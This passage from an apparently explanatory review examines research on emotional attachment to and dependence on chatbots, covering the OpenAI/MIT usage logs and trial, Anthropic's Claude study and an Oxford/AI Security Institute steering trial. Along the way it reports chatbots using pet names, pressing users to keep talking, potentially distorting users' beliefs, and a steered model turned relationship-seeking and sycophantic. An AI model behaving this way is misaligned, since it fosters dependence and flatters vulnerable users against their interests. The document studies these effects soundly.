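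False alarms could also make heavy users look more attached than they are. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags one message in 20,000, and OpenAI counts anyone with at least one flagged message. A person who sends 25 messages in a week has about a 0.12% chance of a false flag. For a person who sends 500, the chance is about 2.5%. Heavy users would then appear about twenty times as likely to be attached, even if the two groups were equally attached. OpenAI doesn't say how it turns flagged messages into a count of users, so this may not have happened. But anyone who uses a message classifier to compare heavy and light users has to guard against it.

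Anthropic's study contains an example of this sort of mistake. Sharma and colleagues looked for conversations in which people treated Claude as an authority over them, for instance by calling it "Master" and asking permission to do things. In the second most common pattern among the 539 conversations they analysed, users instead demanded that Claude call *them* "Master". Both kinds of conversation use similar words, and in such a rare category a modest number of false positives can make up a large part of the total.

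### Where mild attachment becomes severe

OpenAI's estimate classifies people only by whether they show signs of attachment. Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude used graded scales instead, and Anthropic reports that moderate attachment and moderate reliance each appear in one of every 450 to 500 conversations. A headline figure based on these scales depends on which grades are counted.

| Conversations counted | Attachment | Reliance |
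|---|---|---|
| Severe only | 0.08% | 0.04% |
| Moderate and severe | 0.28% | 0.26% |
| Mild, moderate and severe | about 0.9% | about 0.9% |

Anthropic could have used the same labels to report attachment in one conversation in 1,200 or in about one in 106. It is impossible to say which row comes closest to OpenAI's "potentially heightened" attachment. Anthropic's 0.28% of conversations and OpenAI's 0.15% of weekly users are also in different units, so they do not show that people are more attached to Claude than to ChatGPT.

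In the great majority of moderate and severe cases, people were attached to the AI itself, not to a character they had invented. Sharma and colleagues describe one group of users who treated the chatbot as a husband, wife or soulmate. These users kept "memory files" of anniversaries and shared history to continue the relationship across conversations. More than half said explicitly that the relationship was real and not role play. If ChatGPT has similar users, many of their messages may fall outside the 0.4% that Chatterji and colleagues classified as games and role play.

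Most people in the moderate and severe cases of reliance had some human support, but Claude seemed to fill gaps in it. Some complained that therapy had never helped them or that their family wouldn't understand, and some worried about reaching their message limit. A smaller number had strong support from other people and still relied heavily on Claude.

Conversations rated higher for attachment also tended to be rated higher for Claude's potential to distort a person's beliefs, values or actions. This is a reason to take attachment seriously, but Claude gave both ratings from the same transcript, so an intense conversation could have raised both even if attachment doesn't make people easier to mislead.

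Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential for distortion in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Software came up in about 40% of all conversations, so a low average across Claude's traffic is weak evidence about the risk to someone asking whether to leave their husband.

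## ChatGPT's heaviest voice users: emotional use concentrated in a few people

Researchers have to follow the same people across conversations to tell whether many people confide in ChatGPT occasionally or a few do so constantly, because an average across all traffic cannot show the difference. Phang and colleagues did this for three months, starting in late 2024, in the half of the OpenAI and MIT project that used ordinary ChatGPT traffic. OpenAI's researchers did the analysis, and MIT's advised on the survey questions.

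The people the team followed all used Advanced Voice Mode, in which a person talks and ChatGPT immediately answers in speech. The team expected live voice to draw out more emotion than text. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe early hints of this in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. People who tested the voice for OpenAI thanked the chatbot more often and told it "I'll miss you" when the testing ended.

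### Who counted as a heavy user

On each day of the study, OpenAI ranked people by how many messages they had sent in Advanced Voice Mode. Anyone who reached the top 1,000 counted as a heavy user for the rest of the study, even if they barely spoke to ChatGPT again. A random sample of Advanced Voice Mode users served as the control group.

The top 1,000 users by message count is an extreme definition of heavy use. ChatGPT had more than 400 million weekly users by February 2025, so 1,000 people would be about one in 400,000. Counting messages also favours people who talk in short bursts. A man who spends an hour each night talking slowly about his late wife may send fewer messages than a student practising Spanish phrases, and only the student might make the top 1,000.

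The team ran about 36 million classifications on more than 3 million conversations. The nearly 40 million "interactions" in OpenAI's announcement are probably these classifications. Five broad classifiers checked each conversation for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem issues and possible dependence. Twenty narrower ones then looked for specific emotional cues. One of these checked whether the user preferred the chatbot to humans for emotional discussions, with "It's easier to talk to you than to my friends" given as an example.

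A narrow classifier ran only if a related broad one had returned a yes. Otherwise the program recorded a no. This saved a lot of computing but left some cues uncounted. If ChatGPT called someone "honey" while explaining a recipe, for instance, the broad classifiers would probably return a no and the pet name would go uncounted. The classifiers also ran on transcripts, so they could not detect vocal cues such as a trembling voice.

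Phang and colleagues checked each classifier against only a small set of internal examples. They acknowledge that the classifiers sometimes mislabel conversations, and they present the results as general patterns.

### Most heavy users rarely showed affective cues

The main analysis included only heavy users who held more than 80% of their conversations in English, about 6,000 people. For each classifier, the team calculated the share of each person's voice conversations that triggered it, then ranked people from the lowest share to the highest.

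Frequent emotional use was unusual even among ChatGPT's heaviest voice users. Most classifiers flagged fewer than 1% of most users' conversations, or none. The share flagged rose steeply only in the top tenth of users, and passed 50% for a small number of them.

An average would not reveal this. The table below shows two invented groups of ten people, each of whom has 100 conversations.

| Person | Affective conversations, group A | Affective conversations, group B |
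|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6 |
| 2 | 0 | 6 |
| 3 | 0 | 6 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 |
| 5 | 0 | 7 |
| 6 | 0 | 7 |
| 7 | 0 | 7 |
| 8 | 2 | 7 |
| 9 | 6 | 7 |
| 10 | 58 | 7 |
| Average | 6.6 | 6.6 |

Phang and colleagues found that heavy voice users resemble group A, where most people never talk about anything personal and person 10 accounts for 58 of the 66 affective conversations. Person 10 is the only one in either group whose use of the chatbot is mostly emotional. In group B, everyone occasionally talks about something personal. A company that looked only at the average could not tell the groups apart, because 6.6% of conversations are affective in both.

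The team ranked people separately for each classifier, so the person who most often seeks support may not be the one who most often hears pet names. The rankings therefore do not show how many people were near the top on several measures at once, which would better indicate how many have an intense relationship with ChatGPT.

Long conversations could also exaggerate the concentration, because a single flagged remark marks the whole conversation. When the team corrected for length in conversations from the trial, the heaviest users' scores fell somewhat, but the overall pattern remained. The team does not report the same test for ordinary traffic, but length alone seems unlikely to produce a gap between under 1% and over 50%.

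Heavy users triggered every classifier more often than the control group did. The paper highlights three that they may have triggered more than twice as often, all of which concern ChatGPT's behavior: using pet names, making demands on the user, and expressing a wish, such as wanting the user to keep talking. Heavy users who had saved standing instructions for how ChatGPT should reply showed much the same spread of affective cues as those who had not. This suggests that saved instructions to act like a partner don't explain the difference, though users could still have asked for pet names in the conversation itself.

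### How far the result reaches

OpenAI concluded from this study that emotional engagement is rare in everyday use, which is a reasonable inference for English speakers. The sample over-represented emotional use because it consisted of voice conversations, which contain more affective cues than text, and included many from very heavy users. If cues were scarce even in this sample, they should be scarcer in ordinary use.

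The study is much less informative about how many people are in the emotional minority. A tenth of 6,000 is 600 people, and only some of those passed 50%. Nobody can scale that up to all ChatGPT users, because the researchers picked these people for sending so many voice messages. Someone who types to ChatGPT about her marriage every evening but never uses voice could not have been in the study. The results also don't cover people who mostly speak other languages, who may differ in how readily they confide in a machine or how they express affection.

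Some people at OpenAI thought the project was too small and not rigorously designed, three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries. The complaint about size does not fit the log analysis well, since 6,000 people are enough to show that a distribution is lopsided. Because of these doubts, the safety researchers were unsure how hard to press the product team on their suggestion to nudge people in very long sessions to take a break. OpenAI adopted the idea only months later, after reports of severe effects on some users.

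### What the heavy users said about ChatGPT

In mid-November 2024, the team showed both groups a pop-up survey about their experience with ChatGPT. It received 4,076 replies, 2,333 from the control group and 1,743 from heavy users. People rated how far they agreed with statements such as "I consider ChatGPT to be a friend", and the team converted the answers to a scale from −2 to 2.

Heavy users and control users gave similar answers on average. Heavy users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend, to find talking to it more comfortable than talking face to face, and to expect to be upset if its voice or personality changed. Only a minority of either group saw it as a friend or preferred it to talking in person. Control users said they relied on ChatGPT slightly more for finding things out and enjoyed casual conversation with it slightly more.

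Concentrated emotional use would produce small gaps like these. Suppose nine in ten heavy users answer as control users do, and the rest score two points higher. The heavy users' average would be only 0.2 points higher, even though one in ten of them feels very differently about ChatGPT.

The survey is weak evidence about how common such feelings are, because people chose whether to answer it. Someone who is fond of ChatGPT might be keener to fill it in, or might resent the interruption. The pop-up also appeared only on the ChatGPT website, whereas Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only in the mobile app. People who talked to ChatGPT only on their phones never saw the questions.

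The survey was most useful when the team linked people's answers to the labels on their conversations. For privacy reasons, they did this only for heavy users, and only about 400 of those had answered the survey and held more than 80% of their conversations in English. Users who agreed that ChatGPT was a friend had conversations with more affective cues. They more often sought support, expressed affection and attributed human qualities to the chatbot, and ChatGPT more often called them by pet names.

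This suggests that the classifiers detect something real. But some of the agreement is to be expected, because the classifier for affectionate language lists "You're a great friend" among its examples, and a person who calls ChatGPT a friend in a survey has probably called it one in conversation too. The result also doesn't show whether the friendship is good or bad for the user.

For the later study *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, Sehgal, Folk and colleagues (2026) collected the ChatGPT histories of 766 volunteers who had also completed a standard questionnaire about depression symptoms. Among volunteers with at least moderate symptoms, 2.2% of conversations showed signs of loneliness or isolation, compared with 0.8% among the others. In a subset chosen to include many conversations about health, volunteers with at least moderate symptoms sought support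 in 11.3% of conversations, compared with 5.3% for the others.

Both gaps are clear, but they are between group averages. When Sehgal and colleagues tried to predict from language alone who had at least moderate symptoms, their best model scored 0.591, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. So even a company with a person's full chat history would often be wrong about whether that person was depressed. The study also cannot show whether ChatGPT made anyone's symptoms better or worse.

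### Most people's habits stayed flat or became less emotional

Phang and colleagues also looked at whether heavy users became more emotional with ChatGPT over time. For each person with at least 14 days of use, roughly the more active half of the group, they calculated the fraction of conversations each day that triggered a classifier and fitted a straight line to those daily fractions. The trend was flat or downward for most people and upward for a small group.

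The flat and falling lines are mildly reassuring. If talking to ChatGPT usually drew people into ever more emotional use, most lines should have risen. But the team began tracking people only once they were already using it very heavily. Someone whose partner has left her might talk to ChatGPT more each night, enter the study on her worst day, and then slowly recover. Her line would slope downwards because she came to lean on ChatGPT before the tracking began.

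Some of the rising lines may be due to chance. If a person had two conversations a day for fourteen days, each with the same 10% chance of containing a certain cue, the fitted line would still rise by 18 percentage points or more about one time in six. The paper does not compare the number of rising lines with the number expected by chance, so the group whose emotional use really grew may be smaller than it looks.

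Other research suggests that people's habits change slowly. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot for six months in 2024. Individuals barely changed how they used it. Usage across all users changed about three times as much, mainly because new users behaved differently from earlier ones. The study looked at general tasks, however, and emotional habits may be less stable than the habit of looking up facts.

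Emotional use seems to have grown over a longer period. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) analysed the ChatGPT histories of 300 people from December 2022 to January 2026. More of them came to treat ChatGPT as a companion, and conversations about mental health became more common. This is compatible with the mostly flat trends among heavy voice users, because three months may be too short to show a slow change. People who started using ChatGPT later may also account for some of the rise, as newcomers did on Bing Copilot.

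### The model or the person's life

Phang and colleagues could not tell whether ChatGPT's behaviour or something in users' lives had caused emotional use to rise among the people who showed an increase. Two people's conversations might both become more affectionate in December, one because her mother has just died, and the other, after an uneventful month, because ChatGPT has been flattering him and he has come to enjoy it. The data could show the same rise for both. The team had only labels and survey answers, with no information about bereavements, break-ups or moves to a new city. Even ChatGPT's increased use of pet names would not settle the cause, because the user might have used them first.

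A model change that reaches everyone at once is a better test, because users' personal problems do not all begin at the same time. Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, studied 137,154 posts from a large online forum about ChatGPT. Posts about emotional attachment to the chatbot and about using it for therapy began to increase soon after OpenAI released the GPT-4o model in May 2024.

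That timing suggests the model was responsible but doesn't prove it, and Dai and colleagues make no formal claim about cause. Their method allowed a trend to change slope only on the dates of twelve major releases, so it would have matched any rise that began around then to one of them. OpenAI also added other features in the same months, including memory of past conversations and Advanced Voice Mode. And what people find worth posting may change even if their use of ChatGPT does not.

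Some forum users also react strongly when OpenAI changes the model. In the week after the company replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, at least 406 of 1,332 posts complaining about the change, or 30%, involved emotional use. Forum posts don't measure how many users were upset, but the people who wrote these clearly cared which model they used.

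## The four-week ChatGPT trial: heavier use went with loneliness and dependence

OpenAI and MIT designed the other half of their project to separate a chatbot's effects on people from what was already happening in their lives. They recruited 2,539 people through CloudResearch, a service that finds volunteers for online studies, and offered them $100 for finishing. Each participant received a ChatGPT account running GPT-4o and was asked to use it for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Only 981 completed the trial.

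Fang and colleagues randomly assigned participants to one of nine conditions, each pairing one of three versions of ChatGPT with one of three kinds of daily task. One version allowed only text. The other two used Advanced Voice Mode with a few extra lines of instructions. The neutral voice was instructed to be formal and efficient and to control its emotions. The engaging voice was instructed to be "delightful, spirited, and captivating", to express feelings openly and to reflect the user's own.

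People with personal tasks got a daily prompt, such as asking ChatGPT to help them reflect on a treasured memory. Those with non-personal tasks got prompts such as asking for help with a budget. The rest had open-ended conversations with no prompt. Each condition ended with about 109 people, and none had fewer than 99.

The assignments only loosely controlled how participants used ChatGPT. Participants could use their accounts however they liked after finishing the daily task, and those in the voice groups could also type, because OpenAI had no way to switch text off. For example, a woman assigned to discuss budgeting with the neutral voice could then spend the evening typing about her marriage.

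The trial had four outcomes, each an average of a person's answers to a questionnaire.

| Outcome | What a higher score means | Range | First measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | Feeling more isolated | 1 to 4 | Before the trial |
| Socialising | More contact with family and friends | 0 to 5 | Before the trial |
| Emotional dependence | More felt need for the chatbot and more distress without it | 1 to 5 | End of week one |
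| Problematic use | More preoccupation with ChatGPT and less control over using it | 1 to 5 | End of week one |

### No detectable effect of the assigned conditions

Fang and colleagues revised their paper in October 2025. MIT's page for it lists no journal. In the revised abstract, they report that they detected no significant effects of the conditions on any of the four outcomes. This null result deserves more weight than the trial's other findings because only the conditions were randomly assigned.

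The conditions did change the conversations, so the lack of an effect can't be explained by everyone having had much the same experience. People given personal tasks showed more affective cues than the others. The engaging voice also produced more of these cues than the neutral voice, although the people talking to it did not clearly show more in return.

The trial could still have missed a small effect. About 327 people used each version of ChatGPT. With groups of that size, and no other adjustments, a trial has a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference of about 0.22 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread). If loneliness scores had a standard deviation of 0.6 points, that would be 0.13 points on the scale from 1 to 4. A difference between two of the nine individual conditions would have to be nearly twice as large to have the same chance of being detected.

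The first version of the paper drew many more conclusions from the same data. Personal conversations went with slightly more loneliness than open-ended ones, but with less dependence and problematic use. Both voices went with less of all three than text did. These advantages shrank as people used ChatGPT for longer, and people who spent a lot of time with the neutral voice socialised less and had more problematic use than comparable text users.

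Those comparisons adjusted for how long each person had used ChatGPT. This adjustment can undo the benefit of random assignment, because people decided how much to use ChatGPT after being assigned a condition, and the condition may have influenced that decision.

Suppose that 100 people use text and 100 use voice. In each group, 20 are lonely and score 3, while the other 80 score 2. Neither version affects loneliness, but lonely people talk for longer, and voice makes everyone talk for longer. In the text group, 10 of the lonely people and 8 of the others talk a lot. In the voice group, 18 of the lonely people and 40 of the others do.

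| | Average loneliness, text | Average loneliness, voice |
|---|---|---|
| People who talk a lot | 2.56 | 2.31 |
| People who talk a little | 2.12 | 2.05 |
| Everyone | 2.20 | 2.20 |

In every row, voice users look less lonely than text users who talk for a similar time, even though voice has not made anyone less lonely. It has only moved many contented people into the group that talks a lot. This may well have happened to some extent in the real trial, since Phang and colleagues found that the most common condition among the top tenth of users was the engaging voice with no set task.

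The way the team measured time could add to the problem. Only the voice groups had recordings to time, so the team estimated time in every group from the gaps between messages. They counted gaps of up to a minute in full and any longer gap as 15 seconds. Someone who spends three minutes reading a long answer before replying is therefore credited with 15 seconds. Phang and colleagues found that the method tends to underestimate the time people spend, and they note that it may do so more for text. If so, a text user with the same recorded time as a voice user has probably spent more time with ChatGPT.

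Either problem could produce contrasts like those in the first version. The revised result should replace them, so the trial no longer supports the claim that personal conversations make people lonelier, or the more surprising claim that they protect against dependence.

### Average loneliness fell

Participants as a whole were less lonely at the end of the four weeks than at the start, but they also socialised less. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the results can't show whether it caused either change.

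Other things could have lowered the average. People may be more likely to join a month-long online study when they have few plans and feel somewhat isolated, and such periods often pass. Having a small daily task may also help. People may answer a loneliness questionnaire differently when they have seen the questions before. Phang and colleagues say they would add a group with no chatbot if they ran the trial again, and several later trials have included one.

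The two averages at least suggest that loneliness and time with other people should be treated separately, since a person can see their friends less for a month without feeling lonelier.

### More time with ChatGPT, worse scores

The result that made the news was that participants who chose to use ChatGPT more had worse outcomes, whatever condition they were assigned to. Most used it for roughly the minimum of 140 minutes over the four weeks, but a small number used it for far longer.

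The first version of the paper reports a coefficient for each outcome: 0.03 for loneliness, −0.05 for socialising, 0.10 for dependence and 0.04 for problematic use. Each coefficient is the expected difference in final score between two people who started with the same score, if one spent one more unit of time a day with ChatGPT than the other.

The size of the effect depends on the unit of time. If the unit is a minute, someone who talked for ten more minutes a day would score a full point higher on the dependence scale, which spans only four points. If it is a standard deviation of daily time, someone well above average would score only a tenth of a point higher, and hardly anyone would need to worry.

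The coefficient of −0.05 is more plausibly per minute than per standard deviation of time used. Phang and colleagues report a correlation of −0.217 between time used and change in socialising. With that correlation, a coefficient of −0.05 per standard deviation would mean that changes in socialising had a standard deviation of only about 0.23 points on a scale from 0 to 5. Questionnaire answers usually vary more than that over a month, even when nothing in people's lives has changed.

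Taking the unit as a minute, the table shows what ten extra minutes a day would go with.

| Outcome | Difference in points | As a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | +0.3 | 10% |
| Socialising | −0.5 | 10% |
| Emotional dependence | +1.0 | 25% |
| Problematic use | +0.4 | 10% |

These differences are substantial, but the calculation assumes that each additional minute a day goes with the same difference in score. Few participants talked for close to ten minutes a day above the minimum, so the evidence for that assumption is limited at that level of use.

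Time spent using ChatGPT also explains little of the difference in how people fared. Its correlation of −0.217 with the change in socialising means that it accounts for about 5% of the variation (0.217 squared is 0.047), so plenty of heavy users must have kept seeing their friends as before.

The coefficient compares heavier users with lighter ones at the end of the month, so it doesn't show that heavy users became lonelier. If everyone started with a loneliness score of 2.2, and light users fell to 2.0 while heavy users fell to 2.1, the heavy users would end the month lonelier than the light users but less lonely than when they started.

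Heavy users may have got worse over the month. When Phang and colleagues divided the participants into tenths by time spent using ChatGPT, the highest tenths had significant falls in socialising and significant rises in dependence and problematic use. They do not list loneliness among these changes, so the evidence of worsening is better for the other three outcomes than for loneliness, the one in the headlines.

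### Did the extra time cause the worse scores?

Participants chose how long to talk to ChatGPT, so the comparison between heavy and light users is observational, like a survey, though with better measurements than most surveys have.

Another possible explanation is that isolated people use chatbots more. Phang and colleagues looked into this by examining how much participants socialised, and found three weak correlations that at first seem contradictory.

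| Relationship | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Starting socialising and time used | −0.09 |
| Time used and change in socialising | −0.217 |
| Starting socialising and change in socialising | −0.069 |

People who socialised less at the start used ChatGPT a little more, and socialising tended to decline among people who used it more. Yet the people who were least sociable at the start tended to socialise slightly more by the end, while the most sociable tended to socialise less.

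Phang and colleagues suggest that this is regression to the mean, in which unusually high or low scores tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. Someone who fills in the first questionnaire after a week in bed with flu will probably report more contact with friends a month later, however they use ChatGPT in between. High scores tended to fall and low scores tended to rise on all four outcomes.

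Regression to the mean doesn't explain why heavier users fared worse on socialising. They started out slightly less sociable, and less sociable people tended to improve, so heavier users should have improved slightly too. Multiplying the two correlations with starting socialising (−0.09 × −0.069) gives a rough expected correlation of about +0.006 between time spent and change in socialising. The actual correlation was −0.217, and adjusting for starting scores makes it very slightly stronger, at about −0.22.

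This is good evidence that heavy users did not end the month less sociable merely because they started out that way. A fixed trait such as shyness doesn't easily explain this either. A shy man may see few people and talk to ChatGPT a lot, but if his shyness doesn't change over the four weeks, there is no particular reason to expect his socialising score to fall.

The case is weaker for loneliness. The regression compares people with the same starting score, but a single questionnaire measures loneliness imperfectly. Two women might both score 2.0 on the first day, even though one of them usually scores 2.6 and is less lonely that day because her sister is visiting. If she talks to ChatGPT more because she is usually lonelier, she will end the month with more hours and a higher score, and the regression will attribute some of the difference in scores to her hours. This sort of error could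 more easily explain a coefficient as small as 0.03 than the fall in heavy users' socialising.

### Events during the month

Starting scores can't account for events during the month, such as a break-up or a broken leg, that leave someone both lonelier and with more time for ChatGPT. Socialising less might also lead directly to heavier use. If a woman's closest friend moves abroad mid-month, she may start telling ChatGPT about her day because she can no longer tell her friend. The trial would record a heavy user whose socialising had fallen, just as it would if ChatGPT had drawn her away from her friend.

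The order of events could help distinguish these possibilities. Participants answered questions about their emotional state every week, and the team had a record of every message. If heavier use came before increased loneliness, that would suggest that use causes loneliness, while the reverse order would suggest that loneliness causes use. But four weeks is a short time for such an analysis. The twelve-month study that Hedrih describes was better suited to it and found signs of both effects.

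The coefficient for dependence, 0.10, is the largest of the four and the least surprising. People who feel that they need something generally use it more, which is another reason to expect a correlation whatever the cause. The questions about problematic use also overlap with time spent, because they ask about losing control over use.

The revised abstract reports that people who trusted the chatbot more, or felt more socially attracted to it, were more dependent on it and had more problematic use. Such trust or attraction could lead people both to use ChatGPT more and to miss it more, even if the time spent had no effect. But trust might also grow with use, in which case heavier use would lead to dependence partly by increasing trust.

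### The best case that time did matter

The time spent with ChatGPT may still have done harm. More time went with worse results on all four outcomes. This relationship held regardless of the assigned condition, so it doesn't depend on anything specific to voice or personal prompts. Among the highest tenths of users, three of the outcomes worsened during the trial. Starting scores, the most obvious confounder, don't explain the decline in socialising.

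Heavy use could also increase loneliness by displacing time with other people. Someone who spends an hour of the evening with ChatGPT can't spend that hour on the phone to a friend. This displacement should be slight at five minutes a day and more noticeable at an hour, which roughly fits a problem that shows up mainly among the heaviest users.

Longer use could harm people even though the trial found no significant difference between the assigned conditions. If some versions of ChatGPT keep people talking for longer, the resulting difference in outcomes would probably be too small for the trial to detect. Suppose the engaging voice added one minute a day to the average person's use. At 0.10 points a minute, it would raise average dependence by 0.10 points. If dependence scores had a standard deviation of 0.7, the trial could only reliably detect a difference of about 0.15 points or more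 between two versions.

A better test would randomise how long people use the chatbot. Researchers could limit one group to five minutes a day and ask another for forty, then compare everyone assigned to each group, including those who ignored the instructions. This would show whether time spent chatting has an effect by itself, although someone who talks for forty minutes because a researcher asked them to may not be affected in the same way as someone who cannot stop.

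The evidence makes it reasonable to think that heavier use affected how much people socialised, but doesn't prove it. The case that heavier use caused loneliness is weaker. Heavier use and dependence probably reinforce each other, and this trial can't show how much of the relationship runs in each direction.

### Low dependence and a late starting point

Average emotional dependence was 1.45 on a scale that starts at 1, so most participants did not crave ChatGPT. A person would get about that score by choosing the lowest answer to slightly more than half the questions and the next lowest to the rest.

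Even with this average, a few people could be seriously dependent. If nine people score 1.2 and the tenth scores 3.7, their average is also 1.45. Such a distribution would not be surprising, given how unevenly people used their accounts. But a score of 3.7 isn't a diagnosis, and the questions were first written about other people, so a score may not mean the same thing when they are asked about a chatbot.

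The change in dependence is harder to interpret than the change in loneliness, because the team first measured dependence at the end of the first week. It makes little sense to ask people how much they would miss an account they have not used yet, but any attachment that formed during that week became part of the baseline. A participant who had grown very fond of the engaging voice by day five, and scored 2.5 at the end of both week one and week four, would show no change.

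Many participants had used ChatGPT before the trial, though nearly 70% had never talked to it by voice. Regular text users may already have been somewhat dependent on it, and their questionnaire scores at the end of week one would combine that dependence with any they had developed in the trial by then. Adjusting for those scores therefore removes earlier differences between people, but also some of the effect the researchers were looking for.

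### Who left the trial

The results leave out 1,558 (61%) of the 2,539 people recruited. Participants counted as completing the trial only if they filled in the initial, weekly and final surveys, never missed the daily survey for more than three days in a row, and had at least ten conversations in the assigned mode.

These rules are a sensible way to make sure that people took part properly, but they could exclude people whose experience matters. The results would leave out someone who stayed away for four days because she decided ChatGPT was taking over her evenings, or someone who became too depressed to fill in surveys. They would also leave out someone who found the chatbot dull and gave up in the first week, and who was presumably in no danger of becoming dependent. These exclusions could make the average participant look better or worse than the average recruit.

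Dropout also weakens the comparison between conditions, because randomly assigned groups stay balanced only if similar people leave each one. Someone who felt silly talking aloud to a computer could easily have had fewer than ten voice conversations, while an equally self-conscious person in the text group wouldn't have had that difficulty. The remaining voice groups might then have contained more outgoing people than the text group.

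The results also rely entirely on self-reports. Some heavy users may be embarrassed to admit that they would be upset without ChatGPT, which would hide some dependence. Others may decide, after four weeks of questions about loneliness and chatbots, that they must be lonelier than they had thought. Phang and colleagues raise the general problem of self-reporting but don't estimate whether it raised or lowered the scores.

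The researchers argue that because people usually choose to confide in a chatbot, giving them a voice they did not pick and a topic they did not care about should reduce emotional use. They also warn that 28 days may be too short for meaningful changes to appear. For both reasons, the trial could understate the effects of talking for a year, by choice, to a chatbot set up to suit the user. Participants could personalise ChatGPT with standing instructions and its memory of earlier conversations, but the trial did not require them to.

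### Dependence without emotional topics

The first version of the paper also reported that heavy users with non-personal tasks were more dependent on ChatGPT than heavy users with open-ended ones, which bears directly on the usage logs.

Counting emotional conversations could miss such people, just as it would miss Daniel, the hypothetical shop owner who becomes anxious when ChatGPT goes down. The classifier that Chatterji and colleagues used on ChatGPT's traffic would probably label a request for help with a budget as practical guidance, not as relationships and personal reflection.

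The revised paper's null result leaves little evidence for such a pattern. The contrast was already weak because it covered only heavy users, and people became heavy users after their assignment. Those who talked for a long time despite a dull list of practical prompts may have been unusually keen on ChatGPT from the start, while people with more enjoyable tasks could have talked just as long without being so keen.

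People assigned non-personal tasks may also have discussed personal subjects. The daily task took about five minutes, so a participant who used ChatGPT for twenty-five minutes a day had about twenty minutes left, which could have gone to work or to personal problems. The trial's summary of topics shows that people with non-personal tasks mostly asked for explanations, ideas and advice, but it averages over everyone in the condition, most of whom used ChatGPT little beyond the task.

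Other results from the trial suggest the opposite. Among people with no set task, Phang and colleagues found that heavier use went with a larger share of casual conversation and small talk. Heavier users across the trial also showed more affective cues. So the typical heavy user probably didn't ask only practical questions without mentioning their feelings, and a count of affective cues would have identified at least some of the people who scored high on dependence.

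The participants agreed to let researchers analyse their individual data, and the team holds 31,857 of their conversations alongside their questionnaires. The team could therefore sort the most dependent participants by what they actually talked about, rather than what they were told to talk about, and check how many of them a count of emotional conversations would miss.

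## The Oxford and UK AI Security Institute trial: companion-like behaviour raised attachment

In the ChatGPT trial, a few lines of instructions made the voice more or less engaging, and participants could get around them by typing. In spring 2025, Hannah Kirk led a month-long trial in which users could not so easily undo the difference in the AI's behaviour. It was run by researchers at the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. Her colleague Anna Gausen presented the results that December. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (2025), Gausen said that people had sought more AI companionship "even as they were enjoying it less".

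Gausen calls a model "relationship-seeking" if its replies encourage people to treat it as a social partner, for instance by mirroring their emotions. Kirk's team studied how a month of such replies affects people, compared with a month of distant ones.

### Turning companionship up and down

The team used Llama-3.1-70B, a model that Meta lets anyone download and modify, because they needed access to its internal calculations. Outsiders don't have that access for ChatGPT or Claude.

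A language model turns each piece of text it reads into a long list of numbers and recalculates that list in a series of layers. Kirk's team added another list, called a steering vector, to the model's numbers at layer 31. To find the right vector, they had other language models write roughly 5,500 test cases, such as a user looking for emotional support, and paired replies that invite a relationship with replies that avoid one. They then trained the vector, leaving the rest of the model unchanged, until adding it made the inviting replies more likely and subtracting it made the distant ones more likely.

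The team multiplied the vector by −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 before adding it. If someone mentions a bad day at work, the model might list practical steps at −1, and at 1 say it is glad they came to talk.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of several settings and plotted average attachment against the setting, producing a dose-response curve like those used in drug trials. A trial with only a warm chatbot and a cold one could show that warmth increases attachment, but not whether the effect levels off or reverses at higher levels of warmth.

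Steering was also harder to override than written instructions. In simulated conversations, users asked partway through for a different style, such as by telling the model to act more like a tool. These requests cut the relationship-seeking scores of GPT-4o and Claude, which had only written instructions, by about four points on a ten-point scale. The steered Llama's score changed by less than a quarter of a point. Without steering, at setting 0, Llama was as easy to override as the others.

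For that reason, the team's main comparison is between the two positive settings and the two negative ones, leaving out setting 0. The results are easy to misread because they measure the difference between a companionable model and a deliberately distant one, and most people use neither. For example, if average attachment were 36 at the negative settings, 40 at setting 0 and 42 at the positive ones, the reported difference would be 6 points, even though making the ordinary model more companionable had added only 2.

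Steering also changed Llama's sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. Its average score on sycophancy tests rose from 36.9% at a setting of −1.5 to 88.6% at 1.5, though the trial only used settings between −1 and 1. Some participants may therefore have become attached to a model because it agreed with them. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues report that sycophantic AI by itself changed how people approached their closest relationships. They ran five experiments with 3,075 participants in total, including one that lasted three weeks.

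### Twenty conversations in four weeks

The main study began with 2,028 UK adults, recruited through the research platform Prolific to match the census on age, gender and ethnicity. Participants talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

The team randomly assigned each person a subject as well as a steering setting. Half discussed their emotional and personal lives, choosing each day from 25 topics in health, work and relationships. The other half debated 25 British political issues, such as reform of the health service, with a model instructed to argue in favour. The team also randomly gave some participants a model with summaries of their earlier conversations, while the others had a model that started afresh each day.

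Participants also did some weekly side tasks, such as discussing a moral dilemma or whether to give part of a £5 bonus to charity, so even the political group did not talk only about politics. These tasks reflect the AI Security Institute's wider interest in influence. Its *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) describes the institute's Human Influence team as asking what AI can get people to do.

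Of the people who had at least one conversation, 91% completed the final session, and the team found no sign that dropout differed between the assigned groups. This is a major advantage over the ChatGPT trial, whose results cover only 39% of the people recruited.

In a separate study, the team randomly assigned another 1,506 people to the same conditions for a single session of 30 to 40 minutes. Five weeks later, 1,303 of them answered a follow-up survey.

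### More distress at parting, and a peak at moderate warmth

Every Friday, participants in the main study rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with statements about the model. The table shows the average differences between groups, in points.

| Measure | Relationship-seeking model, compared with distant model | Emotional topics, compared with political topics |
|---|---|---|
| Separation distress | +6.04 | +1.90 (not significant) |
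| Perceived understanding | +10.34 | +3.52 |
| Reliance | +2.71 | +8.61 |

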